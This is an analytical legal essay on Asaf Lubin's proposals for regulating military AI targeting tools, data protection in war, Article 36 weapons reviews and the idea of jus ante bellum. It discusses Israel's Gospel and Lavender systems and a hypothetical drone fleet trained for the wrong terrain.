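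These reports support Lubin's concern about data better than any evidence he had in January 2024. Training the language model required more than suspects' calls, because it had to learn how people in Gaza and the West Bank ordinarily talk. If the reporting is right, a whole population's private conversations were used to build military software, whether or not that software ever contributed to a strike.

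### What civilian deaths can show about the software

Shehabi and Lubin also concluded that the scale of death and destruction in Gaza made a strong prima facie case that Israel's AI tools were "not currently calibrated with the aim of minimizing harm to civilians". They acknowledged that Hamas had failed to protect civilians.

The number of civilian deaths alone cannot show how accurate a target list is, because it also depends on whether the army strikes people at home or elsewhere, which bombs it uses and how many bystanders' deaths it accepts. The officers who spoke to +972 said that the army had accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The military replied that it assessed proportionality separately for each strike. If the officers were right, even an error-free list would have led to the deaths of thousands of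 relatives and neighbours.

A quotation in Shehabi and Lubin's own post also supports this view. An Israeli intelligence source told +972 that when a small girl dies in her home, it is because someone in the army decided that her death was an acceptable price. The source attributed such deaths to human decisions rather than to a badly calibrated tool.

One could answer that the thresholds are part of the tool, since the software cannot be used until somebody sets them. That makes the inference more plausible, but it is then mainly about the officers who chose the settings, and a cleaner dataset would not have changed their choices.

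Still, so many unexplained deaths are a good reason to demand the records. An investigator could learn a lot from the thresholds in force on each date, the share of recommendations that analysts rejected, and the number of approved targets who turned out to be civilians. In his 2022 article, Lubin cites a precedent from the commission that heard claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. The commission considered itself entitled to draw adverse inferences when Eritrea withheld information about its targeting.

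### The duties Lubin proposes

Courts and military manuals use the test of whether a reasonable commander would have ordered the attack, given what he knew. In *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* (2022), Lubin objects that a commander who receives bad intelligence will usually pass this test, and that nobody then examines the people who produced it. He proposes a duty of care for the intelligence agency, and would make the state compensate civilians when an unreasonable error causes avoidable harm. Some states currently make payments as a gesture of sympathy, without admitting any legal obligation.

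In November 2019, an Israeli strike on Deir al-Balah in Gaza killed eight members of a family who had been living in shacks on the site. According to the Israeli press, the military had listed the place as an infrastructure target, had not reviewed the listing since, and had never checked the area for civilians. Officials called it an innocent mistake. Lubin regards such handling of intelligence as professional negligence, for which the state should have to compensate the victims.

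Lubin would require an agency to have its analysts challenge one another's assessments and to keep a record that outsiders can later review. He would also presume that a single source, such as drone footage or a phone's location, is not enough to justify an attack. He applies this presumption to the Israeli strike that killed four boys aged 9 to 11 on a Gaza beach in July 2014. Intelligence officers expected a meeting of Hamas naval operatives, and aerial cameras showed figures running into a compound. The military said afterwards that nobody could have recognised the figures as children from the air. Lubin replies that, if so, aerial surveillance should not have been the only means of verification. He would demand less when troops come under sudden fire than when staff have weeks to plan a strike.

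AI makes the rule about single sources harder to apply. A recommendation may draw on calls, images and location records, so an officer could say it already rests on many sources. But if two programs used the same mislabelled record, their agreement doesn't show that either is right. Something similar happened before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Lubin notes that European Command checked the target's coordinates against a database that contained the original error. For the rule to work with AI, an analyst would need at least one piece of evidence that had not passed through the system.

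The 2022 article says little about AI directly. It asks agencies to keep the same standards of verification and documentation when they adopt new tools, to train staff to expect the tools' blind spots, and to assess the effect on human rights at every stage of development and deployment. Lubin's Lieber Institute summary connects this to the duty of constant care in Article 57(1). The Gaza programs took years of data collection, so the rules Israel set itself for curating the data affected the tools' quality. Lubin would therefore apply constant care from the design phase, through "routine and continuous" weapons reviews and human rights impact assessments.

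These demands differ in legal standing. The duty to produce reliable intelligence is closest to existing law, because Article 57(2) already requires armies to verify targets. The demand for care at the design stage depends on Lubin's contested view that the duty of constant care applies in peacetime. Article 36 requires a review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but Israel has not joined the Protocol, and Mimran and colleagues doubt that the article is customary law. They still think that the Gospel is a means of warfare and should undergo a review covering both human rights and humanitarian law. Transparency has the least legal support. Lubin concedes that humanitarian law does not require states to publish how they collected or verified intelligence, but he hopes the prospect of liability will encourage them to do so.

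### The human in the loop

Shehabi and Lubin doubt that leaving the final decision to a person is much of a safeguard, although governments often cite it in response to concerns about these systems. Commanders only partly understand the statistical correlations the systems offer, and they already knew too little about how intelligence was produced to supervise it well. Shehabi and Lubin also take up Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz's argument that AI makes killing routine, so that approving a target no longer feels like a moral decision.

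The first objection is too broad, because commanders have always relied on things they could not inspect, such as an informant's honesty. But they could ask an analyst for reasons and get a fact to check, for instance that someone saw the man carrying a rocket on Tuesday. A high score built from hundreds of small patterns may not contain any such fact. However, an army can measure how often a program is wrong, which it seldom does for analysts. Knowing that one recommendation in ten is mistaken is useful to a commander even if he cannot explain any of them, provided somebody measured the rate honestly and recently.

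Lack of time may be a bigger problem than opacity, because an officer with 20 seconds for each name could not question even a perfectly clear recommendation. Mimran and colleagues think that critics romanticise human judgment, but they also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. They expect it to be hard to avoid in intense fighting. A rule that set a minimum review time, or required an analyst to record one independent reason for each approval, would address these problems more directly than an explanation of the algorithm.

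The loss of moral agency is a different kind of objection because it would remain even if the software never made an error. The duty to verify targets doesn't require the people who decide on attacks to feel how serious the decision is. Renic and Schwarz may be right that soldiers who stop feeling this will also verify targets less carefully, but that psychological claim needs evidence from the units that use these tools.

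### When precautions call for more data

Lubin claims that protecting data in war can in turn protect bodies and property. The claim is most convincing for the requirement that data be accurate. One of +972's sources said that Lavender's developers had trained it partly on records of people who worked for Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry. The source worried that it would therefore flag civilians such as civil defence workers. Checking the labels before training, as a data protection officer would, might have kept those people off Lavender's list.

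Limits on data collection might save lives by making it impossible to produce a list of tens of thousands of names, but they might also lead to more civilian deaths, because an army that knows less about a neighbourhood is more likely to mistake a civilian for a fighter. The second possibility is the strongest objection to Lubin's programme, and Leah West's chapter on facial recognition in the CCDCOE volume is the best place to test it.

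West explains that the amount of checking Article 57(2) requires depends on the equipment an army owns. Suppose an army is fighting in a town where the enemy wears no uniform, and it has a camera over the market that can compare every face with a database of known fighters. If the camera is available and would be the most effective and reasonable way to tell a fighter from a civilian who resembles him, a commander who leaves it switched off may be breaking the law.

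The first objection to the camera concerns the database. West served in Afghanistan as a Canadian officer in 2010 and 2011, when coalition forces collected biometric data from people who visited district centres or claimed compensation for damage. The data had military value. In one operation, troops detained a prolific bomb-maker after matching fingerprints on a bomb to his file. He turned out to be another agency's informant and had once had access to a military base. But most people in the files had only come to see an official, and West recalls never thinking about their privacy. The camera would add the face of everyone who shops in the market. Facial recognition has also made more errors with racial minorities, and a false match here could get someone killed.

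West argues that the two duties do not truly conflict. The right to privacy forbids only arbitrary or unlawful intrusion, and the need to spare civilians helps decide what is arbitrary. Article 57(2) also does not require commanders to use the camera every time. They may consider how long it takes, how much doubt it would remove and how it affects civilians' privacy, and may choose a less intrusive method that works as well. The balance depends on how much control the army has over the area and how much violence there is. In heavy fighting, verification comes first and privacy protection is minimal. Once the army controls the town and the shooting has mostly stopped, it can arrest suspects and take longer to identify people, so scanning everybody becomes hard to justify.

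This answer is sensible and consistent with the work of Lubin, whose five principles West uses. But it also means that privacy rules limit the camera's use least when soldiers are most likely to kill someone because of a match. Protection may be weaker still when the army is foreign. In *Georgia v Russia (II)* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state generally has no effective control over an area during active fighting for it, so most of the state's human rights duties may not apply there. West cites the judgment in support of a sliding scale, but when fighting is most intense, the judgment leaves civilians with little more than the limited privacy protection in humanitarian law.

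Databases also outlast the emergency that justified them. West wants armies to settle in advance who may use the data, how they will correct false matches and what will happen to the files after the war. Nobody did this adequately in Afghanistan. The Intercept reported in August 2021 that the Taliban had captured American devices for reading fingerprints, irises and faces, which could help them identify Afghans who had worked with the coalition. Lubin's claim is fairly convincing here, since a deletion rule or better security might have protected those people from reprisals.

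Some critics see the appeal to precautions as part of the problem. The article *Self-Determination in the Age of Algorithmic Warfare* treats the law of targeting as a rhetorical framework for justifying military AI and the surveillance behind it in Palestine. If more information always makes an attack more careful, an army has no obvious point at which to stop collecting it. West's test sets a limit only where a less intrusive method works equally well.

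### State policy in 2025 and 2026

Governments now discuss decision support more than they did when Lubin complained that they neglected it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general, which affirms that international law, including human rights law, applies to the matters it governs throughout a system's life cycle. Lubin could cite this to support duties at the design stage. But the resolution leaves open which matters international law governs, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

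The older talks on autonomous weapons continue alongside this work. The Secretary-General called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control and regulate the rest. Such a treaty would not cover a program like the Gospel. Privacy International (2026) asked for privacy and data protection safeguards in the design, deployment and oversight of autonomous weapons, partly because military technology tends to spread to policing and border control. *Bytes and Battles*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues for including data governance in responsible military AI. Both bring Lubin's subject into official discussions, but as advice to governments, not a record of what governments have accepted.

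The most detailed state commitments are in the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. By January 2024, 51 states had endorsed it, but Israel had not. The declaration calls for auditable systems with well-defined uses, testing throughout their life cycle, and senior review of the most consequential applications. These measures overlap with Lubin's demands for verification and documentation, but the declaration is not legally binding and gives civilians no remedy.

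Support for even this kind of text has since weakened. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a declaration of principles, but the United States and China did not. A month earlier, the Pentagon had issued an AI strategy that called for AI agents in decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. It argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. That position is nearly the opposite of the caution Lubin urges on agencies adopting new tools.

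American military lawyers can reply that speed and legality are compatible. Megan Ezekannagha, whose work the Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026) summarises, argues that AI can improve compliance through better target validation and less uncertainty. Ezekannagha writes about counterfire, in which an army locates enemy artillery and shoots back. Firing reveals a gun's position and purpose, and software can find it without identifying anyone. The argument is much harder to extend to a system that infers membership of an armed group from a person's calls and contacts.

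## Regulating military AI before a war begins

Engineers choose a targeting program's training data, decide which behaviour counts as suspicious and design the screen that alerts a commander to a potential target. They may do this in peacetime, years before the program is used. Lubin argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that these choices can build violations of the law of war into software, while international lawyers mostly respond after people have died.

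*Jus ante bellum* covers preparation for war. It adds to a traditional pair of terms, *jus ad bellum*, which covers the decision to go to war, and *jus in bello*, which covers the fighting. Philosophers and theologians took up the subject in the 2000s, and Lubin borrows his question from one of them, Harry van der Linden, who asked how states should prepare for possible conflicts so that they start, fight and end wars only justly. Lubin thinks international law should address this question, but he does not claim that it already does.

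### A drone fleet trained for the wrong place

Lubin's main example is an imaginary fleet of AI-powered drones called Emberstrike. Engineers program it in peacetime to operate semi-autonomously in a contested city, but train it mostly on records of combat in open countryside. When war comes, the drones flag people repairing rooftop antennas or clearing debris from building sites. The rules of engagement require a person to authorise each strike, but the alerts arrive faster than anyone can check them. Commanders begin to approve strikes on incomplete information and trust the software too much.

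An invented example shows how sharply the quality of the alerts can fall. Suppose 100,000 people live in the area, 200 of them fighters, and the system flags 90% of the fighters, or 180 people. If it also flags 1% of the 99,800 civilians, it adds 998 false alarms, and about 15% of all flags are correct. If the false alarm rate rises to 5% in the city, there are 4,990 false alarms, and only about 3.5% of flags are correct. Ten officers dividing the flags among themselves, at ten minutes per flag, would need about 20 hours to review the shorter list and 86 hours to review the longer one.

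The surroundings have changed, but the software is the same, and no officer has loosened a threshold or changed any other setting. If the developers had tested Emberstrike on more of the rural records, they would have measured the 1% rate and reported it in good faith.

Engineers call a system brittle if it works well in conditions like those in its training data and fails in others. Lubin's source on AI brittleness dates from 2020, but lawyers who study these systems still describe the problem in much the same way. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) list brittleness among the features that make a system's effects hard to foresee, along with opacity and the risk that an enemy tampers with the training data. They give no failure rates. An army can find out how badly a particular system degrades only by testing it in conditions like those it will operate in.

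Lubin calls Emberstrike "an intentionally exaggerated example". It is also an easy case, because the engineers knew that the drones would fly over a city. It would be harder to judge a system that was properly built and tested for the countryside but that a commander then used in a town.

### Four kinds of preparation

Lubin sorts war preparation into four kinds and pairs each with a humanitarian rule that applies in peacetime, or that he thinks could.

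| Preparation | What it includes | Humanitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | Developing, stockpiling and trading weapons | Weapons reviews (Article 36) |
| Prepositioning | Moving troops and supplies forward, planting malware in an adversary's networks | Passive precautions (Article 58) |
| Intelligence | Collecting and analysing information, compiling target banks | Constant care (Article 57(1)) |
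| Training | Military instruction, rules of engagement, operational playbooks | The duty to teach humanitarian law |

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States mostly conduct these reviews in peacetime, which suits Lubin's purpose. But the United States, Israel, India and Iran have not joined the Protocol, and scholars dispute whether the duty is customary law. The phrase "method of warfare" may not cover software that isn't a weapon. Of the 174 states that Lubin counts as parties, only a handful have acknowledged that they conduct reviews.

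Passive precautions are the defender's duties under Article 58, such as keeping bases out of cities or building shelters there. Governments have to take many of them in peacetime, because that is when they build bases and shelters. Lubin would extend Article 58 to capabilities that a state plants abroad. For example, American cyber doctrine provides for placing malware on adversaries' networks in peacetime, and in 2024 Israel detonated explosives it had hidden in Hezbollah's pagers in Lebanon. He reasons that a state can have civilians under its control outside its own territory, but he admits that this reading is "purely theoretical" for now. One difficulty is that a state that hides an explosive in a pager controls the device, but does not obviously control the person who carries it or the family nearby. Lubin announced a separate article on such prepositioning for the *Saint Louis University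 Law Journal*, but the journal's winter 2026 issue does not include it.

Lubin's argument about intelligence depends entirely on his contested view that the duty of constant care applies in peacetime and to data. His book on the wider subject, *The International Law of Intelligence*, is forthcoming from Oxford University Press in 2026, according to ICoCA, an association that oversees private security companies.

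The duty to teach humanitarian law has the clearest basis in peacetime. Article 47 of the First Geneva Convention imposes it "in time of peace as in time of war", and the United States and Israel are both parties to the Convention. Lubin complains that the treaties give little guidance on how to teach it, so armies' teaching varies widely. He also doubts that instruction can withstand technology that weakens soldiers' sense of responsibility. An army could fulfil this duty and still buy Emberstrike, although a course that taught officers when to distrust the drones would do some good.

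Lubin finds even less peacetime regulation of military AI outside humanitarian law. The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force, and massing ammunition on a border might count as a threat. Planting malware abroad might violate another state's sovereignty, though governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace. Neither rule applies much to engineers who write code in their own country. International criminal law covers some peacetime conduct, including genocide, crimes against humanity and the planning of aggression, but the thresholds are very high. War crimes require a link to an armed conflict. Prosecutors have also rarely pursued companies, which develop much of this technology.

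### What a weapons review could catch

In *Privacy in Article 36 Reviews of New Technologies* (2022), a chapter in Buchan and Lubin's book, Tal Mimran and Yuval Shany are more hopeful about Article 36. They start from the article's wording, which requires a reviewer to consider the Protocol and "any other rule of international law applicable" to the state. Because they accept concurrent application, they conclude that these rules include the right to privacy.

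They also partly answer Lubin's worry about software that isn't a weapon. "Means of warfare" includes equipment and systems that support military operations, so a surveillance system qualifies if it can collect information about potential targets. The reviewer would list the ways the system could interfere with privacy, assess the safeguards, and decide whether any circumstances would justify using it despite the remaining harm. Autonomous weapons depend on a constant supply of surveillance data, so a review might produce rules on what data the army may collect and how long it may keep that data. A significant software update would arguably require a new review.

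They are most concerned for an army's own soldiers. An implant that connects a soldier's brain to a drone could record him off duty or let a hacker reach his personal data. The reviewer should therefore ask whether doctors can remove the device, whether the soldier can stop it from recording him in private, and whether anyone can consent freely under military discipline.

Mimran and Shany acknowledge that states would need a new method for assessing privacy harm. They compare the task with the ICRC's SIrUS project of the 1990s, which looked for measurable indicators of weapons' effects on health. Measuring how much privacy a city loses when drones watch it for a year is much harder than counting wounds, as doctors can do.

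Their proposal is about what a review should contain, while Lubin doubts that most states conduct reviews or that outsiders would ever know. The proposal would be useful to a government that has joined the Protocol and takes reviews seriously. It would probably change little in the United States, which has not joined and does not accept that the Covenant governs its forces abroad. A privacy review might also have missed Emberstrike's main defect, because the drones would have failed in the city even if the rural records had all been accurate and lawfully collected.

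An ordinary weapons review might have caught it. Goussac and Liivoja think a reviewer should identify the conditions under which an army can lawfully use a system, instead of simply permitting or forbidding it. Emberstrike's reviewer could have approved it for open country only. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, likewise describes the review as a "dyadic process" that can help inform commanders about how to use complex technology lawfully.

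Goussac and Liivoja also suggest how a duty to review weapons could apply to states outside the Protocol. The United States and Israel already review weapons as a matter of policy, without conceding that they must. Both are bound by Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. On this argument, a state that fields an AI system without assessing whether its forces can use it lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. The duty isn't confined to new weapons or to the period before deployment, so it suits software that developers keep retraining. But Common Article 1 doesn't refer to reviews, and a government could accept the general duty and fulfil it another way.

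Reviewers may also lack the facts they need, because the company that built the system often holds the test results and may treat them as trade secrets. Lawyers also disagree about how much an update must change the software before it counts as new. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on reviews of cyber weapons, which also evolve, for guidance on when a learning system needs another review. Even a well-run review only applies existing rules, and each country conducts its own. Goussac and Liivoja point out that a review cannot settle how much human involvement the law should require, which supports Lubin's view that Article 36 is not enough.

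### Blaming the designer

Lubin wants lawyers to treat the development of a system like Emberstrike and its "inevitable deployment" as one continuous violation, so that a state or even an individual could be liable at the design stage. He also cites an obstacle to this, the rule that a state breaches an obligation only if the obligation binds it at the time of the act. Deployment is also not inevitable, since armies sometimes shelve weapons and a commander can keep the drones out of the city.

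The commander's choice matters less for state responsibility than one might expect, because military engineers and officers act for the same state. If the drones kill civilians unlawfully, that state is responsible whether the engineers or the officers made the mistake. Liability for design would matter more before the war, when retraining the system could still save lives. It would also matter when one state builds the drones and sells them to another that uses them.

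Criminal liability is harder to justify. The Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and a careless engineer may have neither. An engineer who warned the army that nobody had tested the drones in a city has a good defence, and the blame then falls on the commander who ignored the warning. If the developers hid the lack of testing, the blame should fall on them. The idea of a continuous violation does not distinguish these cases, but a record of the test conditions and known limits would help a court do so.

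### Whether the new category is needed

In *Jus Ante Bellum*, the philosopher Roger Wertheimer complains that writers on jus ante bellum seem to have started with prescriptions they already favoured and then given them a Latin name to borrow the prestige of older Latin terms. Lubin quotes this complaint in a footnote but doesn't answer it. The complaint is partly fair to Lubin, since he was already calling for constant care in intelligence work and for continuous weapons reviews before he adopted the term.

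Wertheimer's standard for such principles is that one can reasonably hope most states will eventually commit to the rule and accept sanctions for breaking it, because each benefits when the others comply. He suspects that every proposal so far might fail this standard. One of van der Linden's principles would have states balance security against goods such as health and education, and Wertheimer thinks no world court could sensibly judge that balance. A duty to test targeting software in the conditions where an army expects to use it meets the standard better. Every state has civilians who might one day live under another state's drones, and a court could compare the test records with the conditions where the software was used. But states would have to disclose those records, and few would do so willingly.

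Wertheimer also reports a blunter objection from Steven Haines, a British international lawyer, who dismissed the idea in a 2010 talk. Haines said that *jus ad bellum* and *jus in bello* are labels for bodies of law, and that no comparable treaties regulate conduct before a war. This is overstated, because Article 36 and the duty to teach humanitarian law apply before a war. But these rules are scattered, and Lubin himself says they do not form a cohesive framework.

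David Rodin, whom Lubin cites as an opponent of the term, prefers *jus inter bellum*, or justice between wars. Rodin's list of subjects includes alliances and relations between armed forces and civilian governments, which Lubin's four categories largely leave out. His term also avoids suggesting that another war is coming. The choice of term makes little difference for a system like Emberstrike, because the flaw causes harm only if somebody uses the drones.

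### A treaty, reinterpretation or non-binding rules

Human rights law would avoid the problem of timing, because it applies in peace as well as war. Yet Lubin leaves it out of his 2025 analysis. He explains in a footnote that he has called for stronger digital rights before and during war but realises "the limits of this discourse". He does not say there what the limits are. One is probably the uncertain status of data protection as custom, which he conceded in 2022. Another is that a system may harm people who live abroad, years after engineers wrote its code, so it is hard to argue that those people were within the state's jurisdiction when the code was written. The right to life may be more useful here than privacy. Mimran and Shany note that the Human Rights Committee's 2018 comment on that right favours preventive impact assessments, including legal reviews of new weapons.

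Lubin leaves open whether the new rules should come from a treaty, from reinterpreting existing law more broadly or from non-binding standards. He thinks military AI may justify a treaty, but expects reinterpreting existing law to be more common and fruitful.

A treaty could state that its duties begin at the design stage, which would settle the question of timing for every state that joined. The talks on autonomous weapons suggest that such a treaty would be difficult to negotiate. Articles of War's *The Future of Warfare* describes national positions that range from calls for a pre-emptive ban to support for continued development under existing law.

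Reinterpretation needs no negotiation, but governments can reject it. Lubin says that the study of *jus ante bellum* has an "anti-positivist agenda", meaning that it rejects the time limits in current doctrine. He also insists that new readings stay anchored in the text, structure and purpose of the treaties, a requirement that a government lawyer would cite against that agenda. Dickinson (2025), in *The Rise of Big Data and the Law of Armed Conflict*, is more comfortable with working inside the law. She lists four ways to adapt it, which are filling gaps, translating old rules to new facts, making policy and creating new legal paradigms. She also defends legal rules against critics who think the rules fail to restrain armies or even legitimise aggression.

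Non-binding standards are the most modest option. In 2022 Lubin proposed consultations that would lead to such standards. He suggested two United Nations groups on state behaviour in cyberspace and the European Data Protection Board as possible forums, and he wanted any consultation to give priority to vulnerable groups and civil society in conflict zones. The Board has the expertise, but its work rests on European law that excludes national security.

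Governments now discuss military AI mainly in other forums. Goussac and Liivoja point to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, the summits on responsible military AI, and the working groups under the American political declaration, where participants have consistently treated legal reviews as important. Lubin's supporters could use these forums to propose that reviewers compare a system's training data with the places where an army plans to use it, and give commanders the result in writing. A state could put this rule in its manual without admitting that any treaty requires it. That would make the rule easier to adopt, but a later government could also drop it.
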